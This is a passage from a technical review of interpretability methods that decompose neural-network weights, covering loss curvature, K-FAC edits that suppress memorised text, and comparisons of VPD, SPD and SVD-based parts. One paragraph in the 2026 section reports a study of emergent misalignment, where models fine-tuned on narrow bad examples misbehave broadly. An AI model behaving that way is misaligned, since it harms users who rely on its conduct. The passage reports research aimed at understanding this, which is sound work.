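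To count the weights that matter, they borrow from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models whose parameters are partly redundant. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the region of parameter space where the loss is below $\epsilon$. The effective parameter count is

$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon)=2\,\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon).$$

With three weights and the loss $w_1^2$, the region is a slab whose thickness grows as $\sqrt\epsilon$, so the count is correctly 1. The loss here is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and its original outputs. Using the training loss instead would count two different functions as the same if they performed equally well.

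Counting the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues gives the same answer in this example, but it fails for the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$. Every second derivative of that loss is zero at the origin, so the Hessian count is 0. Either weight can change freely while the other stays at zero, but changing both raises the loss, and the effective count is 1. The effective count can also depend on $\epsilon$, the change in loss one tolerates. For the loss $0.01w^2+w^4$, it is about 1 when $\epsilon$ is far below 0.0001, where the first term dominates, and about one half when $\epsilon$ is far above that. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of $\epsilon$ an open problem.

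They identify three sources of degeneracy and don't claim that the list is complete:

- The activations that enter a layer may be linearly dependent. If two of them are always equal, one can raise a neuron's weight on the first and lower its weight on the second by the same amount. Every neuron in the next layer provides one such free direction.
- The gradients passed back to a layer may be linearly dependent. In that case, the rest of the network doesn't respond to some direction in the layer's output, and small changes to the weights that produce it have no effect to second order.
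- Two ReLU neurons may be on for exactly the same inputs. One can then add a tenth of the first neuron's input weights to the second's and adjust the output weights to compensate. Attention heads with identical attention patterns allow similar trades.

Bushnaq and colleagues used the first two sources to design new coordinates for each layer, called the interaction basis. This basis drops directions that the activations never use or that the output never depends on, and orders the rest by their effect. They report that a follow-up study of a variant found sparse, modular and interpretable representations in toy models, but that the variant was much less useful for language models. This may be because the basis can't contain more directions than the layer has dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a future version might need more, which would connect it to superposition.

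Some of the same researchers later developed APD, and Braun and colleagues say that research on degeneracy directly inspired it. The learning coefficient underlying $N_{\text{eff}}$ measures freedom over the whole dataset, while APD looks for directions that are free on some inputs but not others, without anyone specifying those inputs in advance.

### One Fisher matrix per input

Curvature can be studied input by input too. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, which they have since revised with newer models, compute a separate Fisher matrix $F_i$ for each input and look for a shared set of directions $h_j$ that explains them all:

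$$\min\ \sum_i\Big\lVert F_i-\sum_j c_{ij}\,h_jh_j^\top\Big\rVert^2,\qquad c_{ij}\ge0.$$

Each $h_j$ is a direction in parameter space, and $c_{ij}$ measures how sensitive the model's prediction on input $i$ is to that direction. One input can have several nonzero coefficients. This is the main difference from gradient clustering, an earlier method that assigns each input to a single group.

The coefficients can't be negative because a Fisher matrix never has negative curvature, and because cancellation would make the parts meaningless. Suppose an input is sensitive only to the first of two weights. With $a=(1,1)$, $b=(1,-1)$ and $e_2=(0,1)$, its Fisher matrix is

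$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\tfrac12aa^\top+\tfrac12bb^\top-e_2e_2^\top,$$

although none of these three directions is the one the input depends on. If every coefficient has to be zero or positive, nothing can cancel, and only the direction $(1,0)$ works.

For the 360-million-parameter model SmolLM2, each Fisher matrix would have about $10^{17}$ entries. Matena and Raffel store the gradients that generate each matrix instead of building it. They compress each gradient to at most 16,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. They also scale every Fisher matrix to the same magnitude, since a few unusual inputs would otherwise dominate.

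They applied the method to four tasks, using 512 or 2,048 components. One component responded most to questions about losing weight quickly, and another to questions about the year in which a famous person died. People shown a component's top examples found a common theme in 78% of cases for a topic-classification task and 90% for trivia questions, compared with 3% and 1% for random groups of examples.

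Some components tracked the correct answer even when the model got it wrong. In a task that sorts users' requests into 151 classes, 20.5% of components had top examples that all shared a true label but not a predicted one, compared with 6.3% for sparse autoencoders and none for gradient clustering. In a sentiment task, Matena and Raffel built a simple classifier in which each component voted for the label that most of its top examples shared. Its accuracy was 88.7%, while the model reached 63.8% without examples in its prompt and 91.6% with six. The classifier used true labels to assign the votes, so the comparison isn't entirely even, but it suggests that the model could already distinguish the two classes and mostly had to learn the format of the task.

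#### Perturbing the components

If a component represents something the model uses, moving the weights along $h_j$ should change the model's predictions more on that component's top examples than on others. Matena and Raffel first had to recover each $h_j$ from its compressed form, which is possible if most of its entries are close to zero. They also removed the parts of $h_j$ that overlapped with other components, unless the two components were very similar. The table shows how many times more the predictions changed on a component's top 16 examples than on random ones.

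| Method | Sentiment | Topics | Requests | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher factorisation | 16.5 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 45.1 |
| The same, using only the gradient for the top prediction | 16.9 | 25.5 | 15.5 | 51.1 |
| Gradient clustering | 3.8 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 33.0 |
| SVD of gradients | 5.6 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The top examples' Fisher matrices were slightly smaller than average before rescaling, so these examples weren't simply more fragile than others. However, some of this selectivity follows from the method, because training fits $h_j$ to directions in which those examples are sensitive. A successful test therefore mainly confirms that the fit still holds after compression and for steps of a realistic size. Matena and Raffel also tried each direction with both signs and reported the larger effect.

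The lower-compute version in the second row produced more selective changes than the full one, but it found far fewer components that tracked the correct answer on the 151-way task (1.8% versus 20.5%). A gradient for the top prediction contains little information about the other 150 classes.

### K-FAC: curvature from two small matrices

Matena and Raffel's directions need not add up to the weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) does split each weight matrix into parts, and its method works on models with billions of weights. The method relies on K-FAC, an approximation that James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training.

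Let $a$ be the activation that enters a matrix $W$, and $g$ the gradient with respect to its output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $g\,a^\top$, as before, so the Fisher curvature in the direction of a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ is

$$\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot g)^2\,(v\cdot a)^2\big].$$

K-FAC treats activations and gradients as if they were independent, which splits this average in two:

$$\mathbb E\big[(u\cdot g)^2\big]\,\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot a)^2\big]=(u^\top Gu)(v^\top Av),\qquad G=\mathbb E[gg^\top],\quad A=\mathbb E[aa^\top].$$

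$G$ and $A$ are the gradient and activation covariances, computed without subtracting the means. If $u_i$ is an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and $v_j$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\mu_j$, then $u_iv_j^\top$ is an eigenvector of the approximate Fisher matrix with curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. This direction therefore has high curvature if activations often point along $v_j$ and the loss is sensitive to the output along $u_i$.

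For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, the two covariances together have 2 million entries, while the full curvature matrix has a trillion. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) reports estimating the covariances for eight image tasks in four minutes, using 128 examples per task, but warns that memory use grows with the square of a layer's width.

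Merullo and colleagues also treat each matrix separately, ignoring any curvature that comes from changing two matrices together. In *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, Haink (2023) found some support for this simplification in image networks, where the largest Hessian eigenvalues of individual layers were similar to those of the whole network.

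#### The pieces add up to the matrix

Put the eigenvectors $u_i$ in the columns of $U_G$ and the eigenvectors $v_j$ in the columns of $U_A$. Both matrices are orthogonal, so $U_GU_G^\top$ and $U_AU_A^\top$ are identity matrices, and

$$W=U_GU_G^\top\,W\,U_AU_A^\top=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j.$$

The sum is exact even though K-FAC is approximate, because errors in $G$ and $A$ affect only which axes it uses.

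As an example, take $W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ again. Let $A$ be the Hessian from the two-weight network, with eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, and let $G$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0.4. The four pieces are

$$W=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{1.8}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\4.5&4.5\end{pmatrix}}_{0.72}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1.5&-1.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{0.2}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}}_{0.08},$$

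with each piece's curvature below it. A matrix with $p$ rows and $q$ columns always has $pq$ pieces, as many as it has weights. K-FAC thus supplies a new set of coordinates rather than a short list of mechanisms, and Merullo and colleagues mostly compare broad bands of high and low curvature.

#### The edit

Their edit removes the low end:

1. Multiply every $\lambda_i$ by every $\mu_j$ to get a score for each piece.
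2. Add up all the scores to get the total curvature.
3. Go through the pieces from the highest score down, and keep them until their scores reach a chosen fraction $\rho$ of the total.
4. Set the remaining coefficients $C_{ij}$ to zero and add the kept pieces back together.

In the example, the scores add up to 2.8. With $\rho=0.6$, the first piece is enough, and the edited matrix has 1.5 in both entries of its top row and zeros below.

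The edit discards the largest piece of $W$ because the score measures how sensitive the loss is to a direction, not how much weight lies along it. By the quadratic approximation, removing a piece increases the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda_i\mu_jC_{ij}^2$, which is 14.6 for the discarded second piece and 4.05 for the first. A method designed to shrink the model with the least damage would rank the pieces by this increase. Merullo and colleagues instead aimed to separate directions that many inputs share from those that only a few use.

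### Why memorised examples look flat on average

Earlier research had linked memorisation with *high* curvature. If a model has learned one example exactly, a small change can disrupt its fit to that example, so the loss for that example is sharp. Merullo and colleagues agree, but they expect memorisation to be linked with low curvature when the loss is averaged over many examples, because each memorised example is sharp in a different direction.

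Suppose 1,000 inputs all depend on one shared direction, with a curvature of 1, and each also has a private direction, where its own curvature is 100 and the other inputs' curvature is zero. On average, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, while each private direction has 0.1. Averaging had the same effect in the two-weight network, where the rare input was as sensitive along its own direction as the common ones were along theirs. Fisher curvature is never negative, so averaging dilutes the curvature of the private directions but doesn't cancel it, although Merullo and colleagues write that these directions "largely cancel in the average".

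Confidence may also contribute, because a model that recites a passage usually gives each next token a probability close to one, and the Fisher matrix is small for confident predictions. Even individual memorised passages could therefore add little curvature as measured by the Fisher matrix. Some of the earlier studies measured curvature with respect to the input rather than the weights, so their results can't confirm or rule this out.

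To test the idea, Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly memorised and ordinary text activate each band of directions. At one late layer of the language model OLMo-2 7B, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did. In the stiffest tenth, activation was 26% higher on ordinary text, and the difference changed steadily across the bands in between. The singular vectors of the weights also separated the two kinds of text in some layers, but without this consistent order.

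### Removing memorised text

Merullo and colleagues chose OLMo-2 because its training data is public. They collected passages that it could recite, which meant reproducing 48 tokens exactly when given the preceding 64. They also collected famous historical quotes whose last eight tokens it could complete, and used these only for testing. They estimated $G$ and $A$ from about 20 million tokens of text. They then edited two of the three MLP matrices in each of three late layers, keeping 60% of the curvature.

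One baseline was BalancedSubnet, a recent method that learns which individual weights to switch off by training on one set of passages to forget and another to preserve. The other baseline kept only the largest singular values of selected matrices. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Model | Edit | Training passages recited | Quotes recited | Perplexity |
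|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.2 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.4 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.5 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.9 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed the kind of passage it had trained on but left most of the quotes intact, while the K-FAC edit suppressed both. This is good evidence that different memorised texts have something in common in the weights, but it's weaker evidence for curvature in particular, because truncating the SVD did about as well on the larger model, with slightly lower perplexity. K-FAC was clearly ahead only on the smaller model. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest singular directions may happen to line up with the main directions of the activations.

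The edit raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20% and changed its ranking of likely next tokens more than BalancedSubnet did. Although K-FAC itself needs no examples of memorised text, the researchers used such examples to choose which layers to edit. Some memorised text also remained. When the researchers varied where the prompt began, the average length of text that the model reproduced verbatim rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim that the edit erases text permanently, since suppressed text often returns after further training.

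The clearest results come from an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on ImageNet after giving 10% of the training images random labels, which the model can learn only by memorising. They then edited its first and last layers.

| | Random label | True label | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
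| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

The first two columns show how often the model gave each label to the mislabelled images. After the K-FAC edit, it usually gave the correct label, even though the training data never included that label for these images. General damage to the network can't easily explain this, and the edit also improved accuracy on new images.

### Facts, arithmetic and reasoning

Memorising and generalising aren't easy to separate in a language model. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7B model on a range of benchmarks, some of which appear below.

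| Accuracy (%) | Original | K-FAC | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia, with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Facts, from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
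| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 | 56.8 |

The edited model lost many facts but could still find answers in a text. The losses seemed largest for rarer kinds of fact. Accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%, while accuracy on a country's largest city hardly changed. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

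Merullo and colleagues did this work at Goodfire. The company's summary, *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, connects the results to Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that models might do better with less stored knowledge and a preserved "cognitive core". If arithmetic belongs in that core, this edit doesn't isolate the core.

#### Does the model memorise arithmetic?

These numbers may mean that the model has memorised sums much as it has memorised quotes. Merullo and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that arithmetic may depend on precise directions that few other inputs use. A general method for addition would have low average curvature if only a small share of the text involved addition. Low curvature is therefore evidence that a direction is rarely important, but doesn't show that the direction is used for memorisation.

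Arithmetic could also fail even if it relies on a widely used mechanism, because removing many directions adds errors to the activations, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A model picking the most plausible of three options can often choose correctly despite small errors. Scoring adds to this difference, because a model that had entirely lost the ability to evaluate Boolean expressions would still get about half of them right by guessing, while guessing would get almost no word problems right.

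BalancedSubnet raised perplexity even more but did much less harm to arithmetic, so a general decline in the model's predictions can't be the whole explanation. The comparison is limited, though, because BalancedSubnet does a very different kind of damage: it switches off a small number of individual weights, chosen to spare ordinary text. Removing equally large random sets of directions from the same layers would be a closer control.

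Merullo and colleagues also show that the activations for simple sums align more with the flat directions, while those for Boolean expressions align more with the stiff ones. This makes it more likely that the edit harms arithmetic by removing directions that arithmetic uses, but it doesn't show whether those directions hold memorised answers or a procedure.

Logical reasoning mostly survived the edit, but there is little evidence that it improved. Across the 27 tasks in the benchmark that includes Boolean expressions, average accuracy fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. In the example Merullo and colleagues give of a corrected Boolean answer, the edited model still wrongly evaluates "False or not (True)" as true. It reaches the right final answer because it also replaces an "or" with an "and".

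### Work in 2026

This line of research is still mainly about memorisation. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* describes Merullo and colleagues' study as its closest predecessor, and *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the link between curvature and memorisation to image generators.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests for flatness in a different setting. Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. If the loss were flat along the weight directions responsible for this behaviour, training could move the weights freely along them, which would explain why the behaviour is hard to penalise. The test measures how a loss based on the model's behaviour grows with distance along these directions.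 Growth with the square of the distance is ordinary curvature, while a higher power would indicate a degenerate direction like those Bushnaq and colleagues describe.

The directions linked to misbehaviour, taken from the weight changes in published examples of misbehaving models, had a measured power of 2.001, so they aren't degenerate. Random directions gave 2.002, so this part of the test doesn't distinguish the two. However, the misbehaviour directions had 6.92 times the total curvature of the random ones. A behaviour that appears only after special training can evidently involve stiff directions, though this curvature isn't directly comparable with K-FAC's average over ordinary text.

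Curvature has done less well at grouping the parts that other methods find. VPD's clustering step usually groups subcomponents that are active on the same inputs. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decompositions fixed and changed only this step. Shared activity recovered the known mechanisms of small networks better than similarity under the Fisher matrix did, the opposite of what Mayner had predicted in advance. Shared activity also remained the preferred measure over K-FAC for the 67-million-parameter language model.

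## How many parts a weight matrix has, and whether they must be orthogonal, add up or stay within one head

The methods described so far place different limits on what can count as a part.

| Method | Number of parts | Orthogonal | Sum to the weights | Can cross heads or layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APD | Any number, set in advance | No | Approximately | Both |
| SPD | Any number per matrix, each of rank one | No | Approximately | Heads; layers only after grouping |
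| VPD | Any number per matrix, each of rank one | No | Exactly, with a remainder | Heads; layers only after grouping |
| L3D | Any number, set in advance | No | No | Both |
| Per-example Fisher factorisation | Any number, set in advance | No | No | Both |
| Bilinear eigenvectors | At most one per input dimension, for each output direction | Yes | Exactly, to the interaction matrix | No |
| SVD of QK or OV matrices | At most the head's width | Yes | Exactly, to the product | No |
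| K-FAC | One per weight | As matrices, though many share a read or write direction | Exactly | Not layers |

### The pentagon

The toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions shows the effects of these limits. Suppose the five columns of $W$ have length one and point 72 degrees apart. The calculations in this example don't come from any of the papers, but they use only the definitions already given.

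The columns satisfy

$$WW^\top=\sum_{k=1}^5w_kw_k^\top=\tfrac52I,$$

so both singular values are $\sqrt{2.5}\approx1.58$, which leaves the SVD's two parts free to rotate. One rotation puts the first write direction along $w_1$. The first part alone then gives the right hidden vector when only feature 1 is on. For feature 2, the parts give $(0.31,0)$ and $(0,0.95)$, and the network needs both. No two columns are perpendicular, so at most one feature can have an SVD part to itself.

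Whether five parts are better than two depends on how description length is measured. Under APD's measure, naming one of two parts takes 1 bit, naming one of five takes 2.32 bits, and each rank-one part adds a further $\alpha$ bits. Averaged over the five inputs with a single active feature, the SVD's two parts take $1.8(1+\alpha)$ bits and the five columns take $2.32+\alpha$, which is 16.2 bits against 10.3 when $\alpha=8$. The columns give the shorter description when $\alpha$ is above about 0.65, and the SVD does below that.

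K-FAC can't single out a feature here either. Suppose each feature is on with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and takes a uniform value between 0 and 1 when it is on. K-FAC's activation covariance then has the eigenvalue 0.0192 once and 0.0160 four times. The eigenvector for 0.0192 is $(1,1,1,1,1)/\sqrt5$, which $W$ sends to zero because its five columns sum to zero. The other four eigenvectors can be any orthogonal basis of the remaining space. None of them can be a single feature, because every feature has a component along $(1,1,1,1,1)$. The gradient covariance doesn't help, since it is the same in every direction of the hidden plane if the features are equally important.

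This failure depends partly on the features being equally common. If their probabilities were 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, each eigenvector of the activation covariance would lie close to a single feature, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. But this is possible only because the input has a separate dimension for each feature. The second half of the network takes its input from the hidden plane, where the covariance is a 2 by 2 matrix and so has only two eigenvectors for five features. K-FAC has the same problem in any layer whose activations represent more features than they have dimensions.

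APD, SPD and L3D each find five parts in the trained version of this model. The SPD result is the best evidence about the number, because Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 20 subcomponents and 15 of them ended up negligibly small. Chrisman and colleagues set the number of parts in L3D to five in advance.

The SVD requires the read directions to be perpendicular to one another, and the write directions as well. The five columns meet only the first requirement. Each part reads from its own input, so the read directions are perpendicular, but the five write directions overlap because they lie in a plane, which has at most two mutually perpendicular directions.

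### Can a matrix have more parts than its rank?

The answer depends on the nonlinear functions around the matrix. Take three unit vectors $e_1,e_2,e_3$ in the plane, 120 degrees apart. A layer that squares its input's dot products with these vectors and adds the results computes

$$\sum_{k=1}^3(e_k\cdot x)^2=\tfrac32\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

which treats all directions alike. Nothing about this function points to three directions, so describing it with two eigenvectors loses nothing. A layer that adds absolute values instead computes $\sum_k|e_k\cdot x|$. The slope of this function changes abruptly along three lines, one perpendicular to each vector, and anyone who can evaluate the function can recover all three directions.

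Shi and colleagues describe a more general 2026 result by Liu about functions of the form $\sum_i\sigma_i(v_i\cdot x)$. An algorithm that can choose inputs and observe noisy outputs can recover the directions $v_i$, even if they outnumber the dimensions, as long as the function meets conditions that rule out degenerate cases. The directions can therefore be unique without being orthogonal. But the result covers only a single layer of this form, and it doesn't guarantee that any of the methods in the table will find the right directions.

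A layer can also compute far more operations than the rank of its matrices. Shi and colleagues review a 2024 construction by Adler and Shavit that computes $d$ different ANDs, each of two sparse inputs, with a number of neurons that grows only as $\sqrt d\log d$. The number of ANDs can thus grow almost as fast as the square of the layer's width, while the rank cannot exceed the width. Adler and Shavit designed these weights by hand, so their construction doesn't show how often training produces similar weights.

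VPD provides surprisingly little evidence that language models' weight matrices need more parts than their ranks. Bushnaq and colleagues found only about half as many live subcomponents as the 24 matrices' maximum combined rank. In the second layer, the query, key, value and output matrices have 15, 48, 226 and 97 live subcomponents, and the two MLP matrices have 462 between them. Each of these matrices has a maximum rank of 768, so none has more live subcomponents than its maximum rank, although some in other layers may.

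VPD's parts could still be better than singular vectors without outnumbering them, because they don't have to be orthogonal. In Christensen and Smith's comparison on a small induction model, SPD matched the model's output distribution with fewer rank-one pieces than a greedy low-rank approximation based on the SVD. This test favors SPD because its pieces are trained to preserve the output, while the SVD doesn't use the output.

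### The case for orthogonal parts

A matrix whose singular values all differ has only one SVD, apart from signs. Two researchers with the same weights will get the same parts, without choosing a dataset, a sparsity penalty or a random starting point. The eigenvectors of an interaction matrix have the same advantage once someone has picked an output direction.

VPD falls far short of this. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model with different random seeds, found the closest match for each part, and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for transcoders, including cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to several layers.

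| Parts compared | Average similarity of best matches |
|---|---|
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |
| VPD components after clustering | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.61 |

Before training, the scores are 0.13 for VPD's directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, so the runs do find something in common. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored only 0.44 and 0.35, so the training objective may explain much of the gap.

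Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much agreement to expect. They argue that a network might have a range of equally faithful decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than repeatability. For example, many other pairs of subcomponents would have worked as well as the two SPD found for the identity matrix, because the matrix fixes the number of dimensions but not their directions.

If that fully explained VPD's low scores, grouping subcomponents that act together should restore most of the agreement between runs, but this clustering raised the similarity only from 0.28 to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't tuned the clustering carefully, so the result doesn't rule out the explanation. For now, nobody can tell which differences between runs are harmless.

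Repeatability alone doesn't make a decomposition right, since splitting a matrix by columns also gives the same answer every time. The SVD's uniqueness would be more valuable if there were evidence that training aligns a network's mechanisms with singular vectors. Franco and Crovella's argument about attention heads gives a reason to expect this alignment when the vectors a head has to match are nearly perpendicular, but not when they overlap heavily.

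### Can a flexible method invent parts?

A method with more freedom can more easily find parts that fit the data but are unrelated to how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every training input has its own component, whose weights alone produce the right output for that input and which is marked as important only there. One more component makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition would add up correctly and need only one component per input, but it would be a lookup table of the training data.

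VPD guards against this by requiring the network to work with *any* mixture of the supposedly unneeded parts. Suppose a network passes a two-dimensional activation through unchanged, and the activation usually points along one of the three vectors $e_k$ from before. A spurious decomposition could use the parts $e_1e_1^\top$, $e_2e_2^\top$ and $e_3e_3^\top$, plus a correction of $-\tfrac12I$ to make them sum to the identity. On the input $e_1$, the first part alone gives the correct output. But turning on the other two as well gives $1.5\,e_1$, and adding only the correction to the first part gives $0.5\,e_1$. Random or adversarial masks would therefore reveal that the supposedly unneeded parts affect the output.

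The same rule should prevent feature splitting, in which a method with a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. Transcoders can keep splitting even a simple linear map, because narrower features reduce their losses. If SPD splits a necessary subcomponent into two halves, both halves are still necessary, so both have a causal importance near 1 and the importance loss goes up.

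To test this on the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the main run's 38,912 subcomponents. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as capacity grew eightfold, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. The number of live transcoder features grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, which ranged from about 4,000 to 32,000 features. These results are good evidence that VPD doesn't use extra capacity just because it is available.

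These counts aren't comparable with the main run's 9,972 live subcomponents because the two use different definitions of "live". The main run counted subcomponents with an average causal importance above one millionth, while the capacity test counted those that activate at least once per million tokens. Causal importance can't exceed 1, so a subcomponent that meets the main run's condition must have nonzero importance at least once per million tokens on average. If any nonzero importance counted as activation, the capacity test should give the larger count. It presumably uses a higher cutoff, so the number of parts depends on the definition of "live" even though it doesn't depend on capacity.

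Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for splitting directly by comparing write directions between smaller and larger decompositions. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the larger one. For VPD, the figure was 2.7% when they compared the half-size run with the one at four times capacity.

That contrast is less convincing than the flat count. The average best match between write directions from different VPD seeds is only 0.48, already below the cutoff. Many subcomponents in the smaller run may therefore lack even one match in the larger run, let alone two.

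The protection also depends on the masks. The divergence between the decomposed model's output and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to be robust to every possible mask, because an adversary can exploit small amounts of interference in circuits that are nearly inactive. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough.

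A method can also find too few parts. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a hand-designed network with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of width 21, where only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share the same source or target neurons, so each group sums to a rank-one matrix. Without the frequency penalty, VPD would not favour 64 parts over eight. Both sets add up to the weights and use one part at a time, so choosing between them requires a judgement about simplicity.

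L3D has neither safeguard. Its directions don't have to add up to anything, and training never removes them to check the output.

### Parts that cross attention heads

A model usually stores the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and likewise for keys. VPD decomposes these large matrices, so a single subcomponent can contribute to every head. Write $V_c$ for its read direction and $U_c^h$ for the portion of its write direction that belongs to head $h$. Leaving rotary embeddings aside, the head's QK matrix is

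$$W_{QK}^h=\sum_{c,c'}V_{Q,c}\,\big(U_{Q,c}^h\cdot U_{K,c'}^h\big)\,V_{K,c'}^\top.$$

All heads share the same read directions. Only the number in brackets differs between heads, and it determines how much a given pair of query and key subcomponents matters in each head.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that in the second layer of their model, which has six heads, no query or key subcomponent lies entirely in one head, and most have some weight in every head. They rightly treat this as weak evidence, because VPD does not penalize a subcomponent for spreading a little weight over heads where it does nothing useful.

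One pair provides a better test. Query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 are the largest in their matrices, and they are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. To measure how strongly a pair interacts in head $h$ at a distance of $\tau$ tokens, the researchers used

$$\big(\lVert V_Q\rVert\,U_Q^h\big)^\top R_\tau\,\big(\lVert V_K\rVert\,U_K^h\big),$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation that the position embeddings apply at that distance. They also adjusted the signs to match how the activations usually point. For this pair, the interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at long ones, in several heads. One of them is the layer's main previous-token head, which places about 60% of its attention on the token just before.

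The researchers then removed query subcomponents and measured average attention at each distance. Removing subcomponent 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. The other removals made no distinguishable difference.

This shows that one part affects the same behaviour in several heads, but subcomponent 316 would be expected to have the largest effect anyway, because it is the largest query subcomponent and almost always active. It also works with other keys, such as subcomponent 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. A more specific test subtracted only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the attention scores, and attention to recent tokens again disappeared across the heads involved. Both tests measured attention, so they don't show how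 much the pair matters for the model's predictions.

#### What this means for the SVD of single heads

An SVD of each head's QK matrix can't represent this pair as one part. At best, it would give a separate pair of singular vectors in each head, and someone would have to notice that these pairs are similar. The SVD would therefore overcount the mechanisms.

Taking the SVD of the large query matrix instead would let a part span several heads, but the singular vectors would depend on how the QK matrices are factored into query and key matrices. If the factoring changes, VPD's rank-one parts can change with it and still behave the same under ablation.

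None of this invalidates the per-head results. A head's attention score still equals the sum of its singular terms, and each head applies its own softmax, so the head is still a real unit of computation. Some subcomponents are also concentrated in a few heads. Query subcomponent 308, which responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", has most of its weight in two heads and very little in the other four.

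The heads that share the previous-token pair also appear to copy different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the spaces that the heads' OV matrices read from, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary. These spaces generally overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or less. Merging the heads into one because they attend to the same place would hide this difference.

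The methods give more consistent results within a head. In Christensen and Smith's induction model, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent account for the attention to the previous token. The key subcomponent matches each token to the position after it, and withholding positional information from the query reduced the attention from 1.0 to 0.09. The previous-token head that Franco and Crovella studied in GPT-2 small mainly uses one singular term. Results from three models thus suggest that a previous-token head needs roughly one pair of matching directions. The VPD results also show that several heads can share the pair.

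That last claim rests on one layer of one four-layer model, and larger models may divide work between heads differently. Nobody seems to have run VPD and a per-head SVD on the same model and compared the directions. If the shared pair is real, the read directions $V_{Q,316}$ and $V_{K,329}$ should appear among the leading singular vectors of several heads, at least wherever the pair dominates the score. Checking this would take little compute.

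VPD has more difficulty capturing a mechanism that spans layers than one that spans heads, because it has to group subcomponents from different layers after training. Its clustering step considers only subcomponents that are important at the same position in a text. An induction head's query and key may be important at different positions, so VPD could fail to group them even if it found both perfectly.

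### What would settle the disagreement

A shared set of models with known mechanisms would help most. Researchers have tested APD, SPD and L3D on the toy model of superposition, while most of the evidence for singular vectors and K-FAC comes from trained models whose mechanisms nobody fully knows. Shi and colleagues point out that a recognisable label doesn't show that a method has recovered the right direction, but researchers can test this directly on a benchmark with known features.

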